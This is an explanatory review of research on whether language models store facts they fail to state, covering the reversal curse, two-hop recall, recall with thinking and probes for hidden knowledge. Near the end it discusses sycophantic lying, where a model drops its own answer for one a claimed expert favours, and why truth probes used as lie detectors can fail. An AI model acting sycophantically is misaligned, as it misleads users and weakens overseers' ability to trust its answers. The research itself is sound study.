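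In one experiment, one-layer models learned pairs of letters that always came in the same order. With sequences of ten symbols, a diffusion model scored 99.3% in the trained order and 43.1% in the reverse order, while a next-word model scored 99.8% and 0%. The diffusion model's reverse score depended heavily on how it kept track of position. A method that mixed position into the stored evidence cut that score to 11.5%, and one that barely changed the evidence or how it was routed raised it to 99.8%.

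Both conclusions can be true because the two teams compared different things. Jeon and colleagues tested getting from the club to the band, and varied whether the gap came before or after the club. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared getting from the club to the band with the reverse. Even in Jeon and colleagues' model, those two directions use different values of Y. A model could therefore share what it stores across word positions and still keep a separate entry for each direction. That would also explain why reversal collapsed when Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the name.

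It is still disputed whether the second entry is tied to the reversed wording or works in any position. One result fits the shared account less well. On the simplest set of facts, hiding only the name was not always enough for the pure gap-filling model, which had to be trained to recover both ends.

### Teaching a model to reverse

The most direct fix is to supply the missing order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, with names kept intact. This helped considerably with reverse questions, but the model learns the reverse order only because it has seen it in training.

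Ma and colleagues tried to do without reversed text. They fine-tuned a model with a billion parameters on 100 invented couples, using sentences like these:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

None of these extra sentences leads from Bob to Alice, yet the model trained on them named the right wife about 50% of the time, compared with almost never when it learned only that Alice's husband is Bob. In the grid, the extra sentences fill the cells that link each name to itself. Training tends to settle on the simplest grid that fits the data, and in the one-layer model that grid now also has a raised cell leading from Bob to Alice.

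The method is fragile. The model scored nearly 100% when the "names" were short, single-token numbers, but only 10% when they were three tokens long. It also learned the shortcut of copying the name in the question, so it answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. The plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" worked in the one-layer theory but failed in the real model.

Many researchers had thought the reversal curse was a basic limit of left-to-right models, and Zhu and colleagues trace it to left-to-right order. Ma and colleagues' model also reads from left to right, so that order seems to explain why the curse occurs by default without making it inevitable.

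The result also bears on elicitation, because the fine-tuning created the reverse answer and did not merely reveal it. In Ma and colleagues' grid, the cell for that answer had no advantage over its neighbours until the extra sentences gave it one. Practice at reversing other facts did not help the next-word models tested by Berglund and colleagues or by Coda-Forno and colleagues.

### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

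Order is only one way a model can tie a fact to the text where it learned it. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li studied another for *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a series of papers that train models on artificial data. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with details such as date of birth, university and employer. After a model had learned the biographies, they fine-tuned it on questions about some of the people and tested it on questions about the others. To pass, the model had to have stored the facts about the others in a form it could retrieve to answer questions.

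The result depended heavily on how the biographies were written. According to *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), a model that had seen one biography per person answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. When the same facts appeared in five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences in shuffled order, the figure rose to over 96.6%.

A likely explanation is that training on a fixed text doesn't require the model to connect a fact to the person's name in particular. If the employer always comes after the same sentences about birthplace and university, the model can predict it from that whole passage, but a question supplies only the name. When the wording and order vary, the model has to use the name because it is the only reliable clue.

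Allen-Zhu and Li also found a way to avoid the problem. When the model trained on questions and biographies together from the start, it answered over 85% of questions correctly, even with only one biography per person. They compare this to studying to pass the test, because the model first learns the facts from the questions, and they consider it unlike how people normally learn.

These results came from small models trained on artificial biographies. But *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same biographies, cites evidence that such models store and use facts in much the same way as large ones. It also treats varied wording as crucial to learning facts rather than just memorising text. So even an exact recitation of a passage, which shows that a model has encoded it, is weak evidence that the model can recall its facts to answer questions.

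### Facts that a model cannot combine

A model can also recall two facts reliably but fail to combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including GPT-4o, facts about invented people. A model might learn that Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The researchers then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in.

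The researchers used 693 such chains. For 450 of them, training included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could practise. For the other 243, the models learned only the two separate facts. They recalled these facts perfectly and did well on the combined question when they could think first, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could check, the right city was about as likely as a random one.

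As with reversal, the difficulty eased when the facts were in the prompt. It also eased when both had appeared in the same training document, and was only partial when one came from the model's original training. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught a model the favourite programming languages of invented people, then asked who had created those languages. Across 17 sets of facts like these, the model knew the new fact more than 99% of the time and the old one about 65% of the time. When it had to answer without thinking first, it got the combined question right about 20% of the time. This was clearly above chance, but less than a third of what it would have scored by always combining the facts it knew. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one older fact made such a difference.

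They guess that the model fails because it first produces Hay as the answer to one question and then needs Hay as the starting point of another. The internal form that suits the first use may not suit the second. Thinking avoids this problem because the model writes "Hay" down and then reads it back as ordinary input.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found something similar in an eight-layer model trained from scratch. The model saw every fact but practised combining only some of them. It eventually combined the practised facts perfectly in new ways. But when the second fact in a chain had never been used in a practice question, the model stayed near chance however long it trained.

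By the fifth layer, the model had usually worked out the intermediate result, the equivalent of Hay. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into output. The upper layers had therefore never learned to look up another fact, and the lower layers, which could, had already finished. When Zhang and colleagues sent the intermediate result through the same layers a second time, the model succeeded on all the types of chain that it had failed.

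That remedy may not carry over to the way developers usually train language models. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that controlled studies usually train a model to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every word. When they trained models on every word, both a standard model and one that reused its layers answered almost none of the test questions, in which the intermediate name had never appeared in a practice combination. They then built models that pass this name to the second round as an ordinary input word, much as thinking does. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained on answers alone, which supports the idea that the name has to change form between the two steps.

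When the model was trained on every word, its accuracy rose for a while and then fell. It could still recall both facts, but it became worse at combining them because the second step stopped working.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a related gap between explaining a concept and using it. The paper calls this *Potemkin understanding*, after the villages that were only façades. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it recognised that it didn't.

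The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. On the concepts they had defined correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example, and just as often when asked to edit a text so that it did or did not fit the concept. They did better at judging whether a given example fitted, with an error rate of a little over a quarter, compared with half for guessing.

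People rarely show this pattern. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get the definition wrong and write bad haikus for the same reason. People's misunderstandings are so regular that a teacher can learn a lot from a few exam questions. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the same questions are a poor guide to a model, whose mistakes need not be consistent in this way. Even models that gave the right definition and also classified several examples correctly did only modestly better on further examples.

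In one test, models produced an example of a concept and later judged whether it was one. They contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so about 32% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which generates reasoning before it answers, contradicted itself only about 2% of the time, yet it failed roughly half of the editing tasks. A model can therefore be consistent and still apply a concept badly.

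This evidence is weaker than the rest in two respects. First, the researchers judged from examples that someone who understood the concept would not make such mistakes, without testing people on the same tasks. That judgment is convincing for rhymes, but less so for Reddit posts where experts had to decide whether the writer was showing a psychological bias. Second, the researchers did not control the models' training data, so they could measure the gap but not trace its cause. One plausible cause is that definitions appear in many texts in similar words, while writing a rhyming line takes a skill that definitions don't teach. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

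For the "knew better" test, a right answer to one question is therefore not enough to show that a model could have used the same knowledge to answer the question it got wrong.

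## How much of what a model stores can it retrieve when asked?

The experiments with invented people show that a model can store a fact and still miss a question about it, but not how often this happens with real facts in large models. Calderon and colleagues, whose paper supplied the Oasis example, measured this for 13 models using their benchmark, WikiProfile, which covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they tested separately whether the model had stored it and whether it could answer questions about it.

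### Stored facts and known facts

One of the facts concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band formed in 1985 by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson. The band's name comes before the bassist's in the Wikipedia article, so the answer to the direct question is the bassist and the answer to the reverse question is the band.

To test for encoding, the researchers gave the model the start of the article, cut off just before "Bobby Paterson". The model then had to continue the text in one task and answer a question about the bassist in the other. Both tasks recreate the conditions in which the model probably encountered the fact during training.

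To test for knowledge, they took the article away and asked the direct and reverse questions, each once in wording close to the article's and once in more casual wording.

Each model answered every question eight times, and an automatic grader marked the answers. The grade of a question q is

g(q) = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers).

Refusals and partly right answers count neither way. The model passes a question if g(q) is above a threshold of 0.5, which normally means at least five right answers out of eight. The two definitions are then:

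- The model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two tasks that include the article.
- The model *knows* a fact if it passes all four questions without the article.

Neither model in the Oasis example would know where the band first played. Model A answered exactly half the questions correctly in each direction, which is not above the threshold, and model B always failed the reverse question.

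Calderon and colleagues measured encoding only with thinking off, because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts. They measured knowledge both with and without thinking. Combining the results gives five *knowledge profiles*. The table shows how often each occurred in two of the strongest models they tested and in the largest and smallest versions of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google.

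| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

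The researchers used a language model to choose details that the preceding text did not give away. It would reject "South Africa" as an airline's home country if the text had already said that the airline was based in Johannesburg. The researchers dropped a fact if a web search found a second correct answer to any question about it. Some reverse questions needed an extra detail to have a single answer. Many films may have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, for example, so the question about one of them also names its director.

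### Most of the missed facts were in the model

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts even though they had encoded them. With thinking, these figures fell to 11% and 12%.

The result of the "knew better" test therefore depends heavily on whether storing a fact counts as knowing it. GPT-5.2 had encoded more than 70% of the facts that it could not reliably give in answer to ordinary questions, even with thinking. It knew most of these facts if encoding is enough for knowledge, but none of them if knowledge requires reliable answers.

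The difference between storing a fact and recalling it is clearest for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Researchers had usually attributed errors about obscure facts to models' lack of capacity to store them. That still seems right for small models, but it explains little of Gemini 3 Pro's trouble with rare facts.

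The paper also concludes that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve what it can access. The Gemma results support the first claim better than the second. Recall failures became more common as the models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, but mainly because the larger models had stored far more facts that they could fail to recall. As a share of the facts encoded, direct recall rose from about 6% in the smallest model to about 47% in the largest.

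Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between questions that followed the article's wording and casual versions of the same questions, and none showed a significant effect. This suggests wording matters little, but both versions were clear and neutral, and the comparisons looked at overall success rates. Those rates would still match if the model failed on some facts with one wording and on an equal number of different facts with the other.

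### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

A fact needs only one pass to count as encoded but four to count as known, so some gap between the two would appear even if a model found all six tasks equally hard.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, whatever the task. Its chance of passing, which takes at least five correct answers out of eight, is 59%. The benchmark counts the fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two tasks with the article, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.406², or about 84%. It counts the fact as known only if the model passes all four questions, and the chance of that is 0.594⁴, or about 12%. The benchmark would therefore usually record a recall failure, even though this model is no worse at recalling the fact than at reproducing it.

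The effect depends on the success rate. The last column shows encoding under a much stricter threshold, which requires all eight answers to be right.

| True success rate on every task | Passes one question | Counts as encoded | Counts as known | Counts as encoded if all eight answers must be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 84% | 12% | 3% |
| 80% | 94% | over 99% | 79% | 31% |
| 95% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 89% |

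The 80% row looks similar to the results for Gemini 3 Pro, which encoded 98% of the facts and directly recalled 72%. So the headline figures alone cannot show that retrieving a fact is harder than storing it.

Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with several other thresholds, including 0.99, which a model can pass only if every graded answer is right. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts at that threshold, whereas a model with an 80% success rate on every fact would have dropped to 31%. The strongest models must therefore be right almost every time when they have the article. If they did equally well without it, they would know almost all the facts at the ordinary threshold, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 did not come close to that. This shortfall can't be explained by supposing that a model is perfect on most facts and unreliable on the rest, because the unreliable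 facts would then fail the strict encoding test.

The gap is therefore real, but these tests don't measure its size. A stricter threshold makes it harder to pass all four questions, which helps explain why recall failures mattered more as the threshold rose.

The comparison between direct and reverse questions is fairer because both sides require two passes. Of the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it knew 82.9% in the direct order and 74% in the reverse order. This difference of about 9 points cannot come from the definitions. If anything, the extra details in some reverse questions should have made them easier.

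These figures also put limits on how often GPT-5 fails a single question about a fact it has encoded. It failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17.1% of such facts, so its average failure rate on a direct question is between about 9%, if it always failed just one of the two, and about 17%, if it always failed both. The same reasoning gives 13% to 26% for reverse questions. When GPT-5 answers without thinking, its risk of failing a single question about a stored fact is therefore lower than the headline figure of a third, but still substantial.

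Another possible source of exaggeration, which is harder to rule out, is that the article extract may help a model guess an answer it has not stored. The extracts cannot reveal much, since the smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts with their help, but a stronger model may guess better from the same clues.

### Are the reverse facts stored at all?

When Calderon and colleagues turned each question into a multiple-choice question with four options, reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. The researchers infer that the models have learned the link between the two names in both directions but have trouble recalling it. In their August 2026 summary, they state flatly that the reversal curse is a recall problem.

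This goes further than the evidence. A multiple-choice version of the Oasis question would list "Oasis" among the options, so a model could check where each band first played, which is the direct order. It could then pick the right band without any link that leads from the Boardwalk to Oasis. The encoding tasks do not settle the matter either, since they always ask for the name that comes second in the article.

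*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests models on multiple-choice questions that omit the person's name. Each question describes a person by one fact and asks which other fact is true of the same person. For lesser-known actors, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each chose correctly about 78% of the time when the question gave the name. Without it, their scores fell to 57% and 62% respectively, even though both models could think before answering. So recognition can also fail when neither the question nor the options give the name. The comparison is not exact, because these questions require the model to identify the person and then recall something else about them. The difficulty also depends on how famous the person is. For well-known actors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.5% without the name.

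There is also some direct evidence that a model can store one fact in several places. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked 230 simple facts, such as capitals and company headquarters, as models learned them. Facts that a model learned for one task often did not transfer to others, and the researchers located different parameters that supported the same fact in different tasks.

If a model stores each direction of a fact separately, it may miss a reverse question because it never stored that direction, even though the fact counts as encoded by the benchmark's definition. In the terms of Calderon and colleagues' title, the model would have an empty shelf, because it lacks information it needed. "Lost key" fits best when a model misses a *direct* question, since it has already given the same answer in the encoding tasks.

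### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without it. Thinking helped most where unaided recall was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

This is surprising at first, because the questions do not call for a chain of reasoning. Nobody works out the name of a bassist. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations:

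- Thinking makes the answers more varied, so the model is more likely to hit on the right one.
- The model infers the answer from other facts that it has stored.
- Thinking helps the model find the stored fact itself.

More varied answers might take a model from zero right answers out of eight to two, but not to seven or eight. Models trained to think became right more often and more consistently, so variety cannot be the main explanation for their improvement. It may be the main explanation for the results with Gemma models, which Calderon and colleagues only prompted to reason step by step. With that prompt, most of the Gemma models gave a right answer at least once for more questions, but were consistently right for fewer.

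To separate inference from recall, the researchers looked at facts that the models had not encoded. Thinking made fewer than 20% of these facts known, compared with 40% to 65% of the encoded ones. The researchers take this as evidence that thinking mainly retrieves stored facts. That is probably right, but the two groups also differ in difficulty. For some encoded facts, the model had narrowly missed one of the four questions, so a small improvement was enough. Facts that the model could not reproduce even when given the article needed a much larger improvement.

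*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) shares an author, Zorik Gekhman, with the WikiProfile study but uses a different method. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question from models that can answer with thinking on or off. With thinking on, the models found right answers that they had not produced in 100 attempts without it. Questions labelled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones, which again suggests that the models were not mainly breaking problems into steps.

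Part of the benefit of thinking came from extra computation, regardless of the text's content. The researchers replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the improvement did not come just from switching thinking on. On the first set, results improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and declined beyond 4,000.

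The filler contains no information about any question, so the model must already have had whatever let it answer. This makes filler a very clear case of elicitation, much clearer than fine-tuning. A model that gives the wrong year without filler and the right year after a page of it seems to have needed more processing, not a change of aim.

The rest of the benefit came from the content of the model's thinking. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but with thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the model's thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with thinking off. In the Nepal case, the first nine kings were enough for the model to name the tenth. Across both sets of questions, these lists helped considerably more than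 filler of the same length. The researchers call this effect *factual priming*.

Priming also makes it plausible that a model can use thinking to answer a reverse question without a reverse link. For example, a model that lists Manchester bands only has to go from band to club. WikiProfile would record an answer reached this way as recall if the model had encoded the fact.

A model can recall wrong facts while thinking. When Gemini 2.5 Flash stated only correct facts while thinking, its final answer was right 41.4% of the time on the first set of questions. When at least one fact was wrong, this fell to 26.4%. Hard questions probably cause both kinds of error, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. So thinking can also lead a model away from the right answer.

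### Small cues and further training

A much smaller hint than a list of facts can also help a model retrieve an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer, often only a few letters, and had them complete it. On answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors in English. Starting with a random token made the models worse, so the improvement depended on which token they received.

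People also find a word on the tip of their tongue when someone supplies its first sound. But the token given as a hint contains information, so it might help a model that was only guessing. The researchers therefore removed the hint and let the models think instead, and the models could still correct most of the errors that the token had corrected. This supports the view that many wrong answers occur because the model starts badly and then completes the wrong name.

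Training can improve recall too. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) rewarded a model for answering trivia questions correctly after thinking. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on trivia questions outside the training set, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on a different set made from real Google searches. The trained model often just reached the right answer sooner, and its thinking did not become noticeably more logical. They suggest that the best thinking for recall is whatever retrieves the fact, whether or not it looks like reasoning to a person.

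Other training does the reverse. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on a specialised subject, a model's score on open trivia questions fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its multiple-choice scores on other tests held steady or rose slightly. The tests covered different facts, so the comparison doesn't prove that the model still stored the trivia answers. But it is a reason not to assume that a model has lost a fact because it has stopped producing it.

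### Newer models

The newest models in the WikiProfile study are from the Gemini 3 and GPT-5 families. More capable models have since come out, and Calderon and colleagues did not add any of them when they summarised their results in August 2026. The exact percentages therefore no longer describe the best models, but the distinction between storing and recalling a fact does not depend on those figures.

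Later tests mostly measure whether a model answers correctly, not whether it had stored the fact. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The remaining 32% could be missing facts, recall failures or refusals to guess. The score also can't be compared with the WikiProfile figures, because Artificial Analysis had removed questions that were too easy for models.

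Refusals can greatly distort such scores. When Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* evaluation asked 1,000 factual questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that wrong guesses carried no penalty, and the average rate of declining across the models it retested fell from 15% to under 1%. Before that change, a low score could therefore reflect caution as much as poor recall. WikiProfile can instead overstate recall because it leaves refusals out of the grade. A model that answered correctly once and declined seven times would score 100% on that question. Refusals and partly right answers made up less than 5% of responses in the study, so this probably made little difference there, but it could matter for a model as cautious as Claude Haiku 4.5.

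## Does a model know an answer that it never gives?

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded only if the model can write it under some condition. But a model might also hold information that appears in its internal activations and never in its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) call this *hidden knowledge* and propose a way to measure it. If hidden knowledge is knowledge, a model that never gave the right answer could still have known it.

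### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, whichever answer the model happens to give. They take a question, a list of plausible answers and some method of scoring each answer. The degree of knowledge is then

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

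If every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, K is 1 and the model has full knowledge according to that scoring method.

An *external* score uses only the model's output probabilities. The researchers tried three:

- the probability that the model generates the answer,
- the same probability, adjusted for the answer's length, and
- the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to judge it.

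An *internal* score can also use the model's activations. The paper used a linear probe to score each question together with a proposed answer. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table gives some of the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

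| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Model's own judgement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

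The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but it gives even the best one less than a 50% chance of being correct, and "Volvo" scores only slightly above "BMW Group". Full knowledge in this sense means only that the answers are in the right order, not that anything in the model marks one of them as true.

### Right answers that never came up

The study tested Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers used about 1,700 questions of four kinds: who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing.

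They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. Each came with the model's correct answer and a wrong one that it gave at a high temperature. If they had used questions that the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to recognise those questions instead of learning to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

The probe gave a higher K than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These gaps are relative, so a K of 0.7 compared with 0.5 is a gap of 40%. Of the external scores, the model's own judgement came closest to the probe.

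For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% when the researchers also required that the model had generated no other version of the correct answer and had assigned the reference answer a probability below 1%.

A preference for answers that the model finds likely can't explain the 9%, because it would have counted against answers that never came up. The probe might have learned such a preference, since its correct examples were the model's own first choices. A more serious worry is that it learned clues about each kind of question. Married people often share a surname, for example, so a probe trained on 500 marriages could learn to favour answers with a matching surname. It would then pick out some spouses whom the model had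 never learned about. Surnames can't explain the results for record labels, though other clues might.

### What a probe can pick up

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain enough information to work out whether an answer is correct, but the model may not work this out itself. Similarly, a blood test can reveal a cholesterol level that the person didn't know.

Researchers can check how much a probe has learned from its own training by training an identical probe on random labels. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, did this with eight models answering factual questions. When a model did not choose the first token of the correct answer, they tested whether a probe could pick that token out from the first tokens of similar answers. The probe succeeded in 27% to 31% of these failures, depending on the model,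 while the probe trained on random labels succeeded in 10% to 15%. The set-up alone could therefore account for some of the first probe's success, but not most of it.

Ruscio and Thompson also tried two other ways of reading the activations, and each found the right answer in a substantial share of the failures. But all three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures, so it is risky to say that the model had the right answer inside it when it made a particular mistake.

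Another check is to read a different model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes that read another model's activations usually did about as well as probes that read the model's own. The models succeeded and failed on the same factual questions about 80% of the time, so a probe could do well by detecting only which questions were hard.

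The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions but none for mathematics. This suggests that models have some private information about whether they will recall a fact, but much less than the raw accuracy of a probe implies. *Inside-Out* tested whether a probe can rank answers to the same question, which this study did not. The same check would work there and show how much of the ranking comes from clues that any model could pick up.

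A probe may also detect recall rather than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when a false answer comes from a strong association in the training data, the model produces it through much the same internal process as a true one. Its activations show that it is recalling an answer, but not whether the answer is correct.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The hope of reading a model's beliefs from its activations is older than the work on hidden facts. Paul Christiano and his organisation ARC described the problem of finding out what a system knows when it knows things that we don't, which they called *eliciting latent knowledge*. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains that asking the model is not enough. Language models learn to continue text, and people often write false things, so the most likely continuation is not always true. Training on human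 feedback can also make models less truthful unless developers take steps to prevent it.

A good probe would solve this problem, and there is some encouraging evidence. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work on "quirky" models in which probes recovered correct answers from models that were giving wrong ones. But in that kind of experiment researchers can check the probe against answers they already have, and they need the method most when they have no answers to check it against.

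Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed how such a probe can fail. They rebuilt an earlier probe on a model with 33 billion parameters, using true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. The probe was right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer, on scientific facts, a subject that was not in its training data. When they negated these statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

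Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think that this problem goes beyond negation. In any set of statements that researchers can label with confidence, the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online and to match what most Westerners believe. A probe could learn one of these other properties and still score well. Some methods avoid labels by looking for a signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, but "most Westerners believe this" would roughly pass that test too.

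### Do truth probes carry over to new cases?

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) later trained probes at every layer of several models. In their main model, a 32-layer Llama, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards. Up to about layer 10, they got negated sentences almost exactly backwards, but by the middle layers they could handle both. A probe may therefore fail on negation because it is applied at too early a layer. But that can't fully explain the failure in Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier study, which used the last few layers of its model.

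Poulis and colleagues also found that probes trained on simple facts did much worse on statements that took several steps to judge, such as a claim about how many cities on a list are in Germany. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes carried over from one set of general-knowledge questions to another, but not to specialised fields. By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that on a broad set of exam questions, probes trained on simple facts generally did better than probes trained on the exam questions themselves.

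In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these findings. They think that a model represents truth in several ways at once, some specific to one subject and others more general. Their probes carried over well between facts, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics, but did little better than chance at detecting *sycophantic lying*. In those cases, the model first answered a science or maths question on its own, then switched to an answer favoured by a user who claimed to be an expert. A single probe trained on every kind of example, including these, worked well on all of them.

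This is a problem for anyone who wants to use probes to decide whether a model knew better, because sycophancy is one of the failures where that question matters most. The result also has a more innocent explanation, which is that a supposed expert's opinion may change what the model believes and not just what it says. An ordinary truth probe would then be right to detect no lie. Ying and colleagues treat the model's first answer as its true belief, but that answer only shows what the model would say without the expert's opinion.

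### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling something in a model a belief, each a matter of degree. *Accuracy* means it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to be right. *Coherence* means it gives consistent verdicts when someone rewords, negates or combines statements. *Uniformity* means it works the same way across subjects. *Use* means the model draws on it when deciding what to write.

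The first three criteria are about how well a probe reads the model, and a probe could meet them all by reading information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along directions that tracked truth. Directions from a single domain made the model favour correct answers slightly more on average, while the most general direction made it favour them slightly less. So the direction that best detects falsehoods across many subjects may play no part in how the model produces true answers. The pushes also had very little effect when the model had initially favoured the wrong answer, which is where evidence of hidden knowledge would have to appear.

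Ruscio and Thompson found better evidence that a model uses information about the correct answer even when it answers wrongly. In failures where the correct answer could be read from the model's activations, they removed the part of the activations that pointed towards it. The correct answer then fell further behind the wrong one, whereas removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference. This suggests that the information was already helping the correct answer, but too weakly for the model to give it. They say they still need to recheck some of the records behind this test.

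In another experiment, they raised the support for the correct answer's first token to the level typical of the model's successes. The model then chose that token in 83% to 92% of the cases it had failed, but most of the full answers were still wrong. The researchers had to know the correct answer to raise its support, and the method worked no better when the answer had been readable beforehand. The experiment shows that more support would have been enough to start the answer correctly, but not that the model had that support available.

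### Would the right prompt bring it out?

Hidden knowledge may be ordinary knowledge that the researchers' prompt failed to bring out. The thousand attempts in *Inside-Out* were not exhaustive, because they all used the same prompt. Model B in the Oasis example would have failed that kind of test too. Once the models were reliably giving the right type of answer, Gekhman and colleagues saw little difference between the instructions they tried. But they did not try to find the best instruction, and they accept that a carefully written one might have done much better.

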